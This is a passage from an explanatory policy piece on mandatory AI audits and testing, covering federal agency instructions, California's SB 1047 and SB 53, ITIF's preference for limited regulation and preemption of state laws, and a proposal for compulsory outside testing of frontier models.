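The idea of requiring audits lasted longest in the government's own use of AI. The day after the NTIA published its report, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test and independently evaluate AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025 but still required impact assessments and testing before deployment for "high-impact" uses. Neither set of instructions required audits of the products that private companies sell to the public.

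California came closer to requiring audits of private developers. Its SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year to assess their compliance with the bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, became law and relies mainly on disclosure. According to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, developers with annual revenues of at least $500 million must publish a framework for their frontier (most advanced) models and can face civil penalties for violations.

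The Center and ITIF have continued to favour limited regulation. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (Omaar and Castro, May 2024) argued that a few concerns about AI call for AI-specific regulation, but that most do not. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations, which *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (Castro, 2026) praised for addressing legitimate concerns "without smothering innovation".

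ITIF also wants federal law to override state AI laws. In ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), policy manager Ash Johnson wrote that Congress made a mistake in 2025 by dropping a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a spending bill. Depending on how Congress wrote it, an override could remove state requirements like California's before any federal requirement replaced them.

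The federal debate over compulsory evaluation has since resumed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require frontier AI companies to undergo outside testing and let the government block risky training. The testing requirement resembles the NTIA's recommendation but would cover far fewer companies, and the power to block training is closer to licensing.

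Several of the Center's earlier objections are weaker against a proposal this narrow. The companies involved can afford auditors, and the tests would apply to one kind of model, not to every industry that uses AI. Testing what a model can do also fits Castro's advice to regulate performance rather than process. Omaar's concern about adaptability still applies, because a test written into law could be outdated when the next model appears. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the tests in law and letting a technical body such as NIST update them. The power to block training is harder to reconcile with the Center's views, because it would let the government act before any harm occurred.
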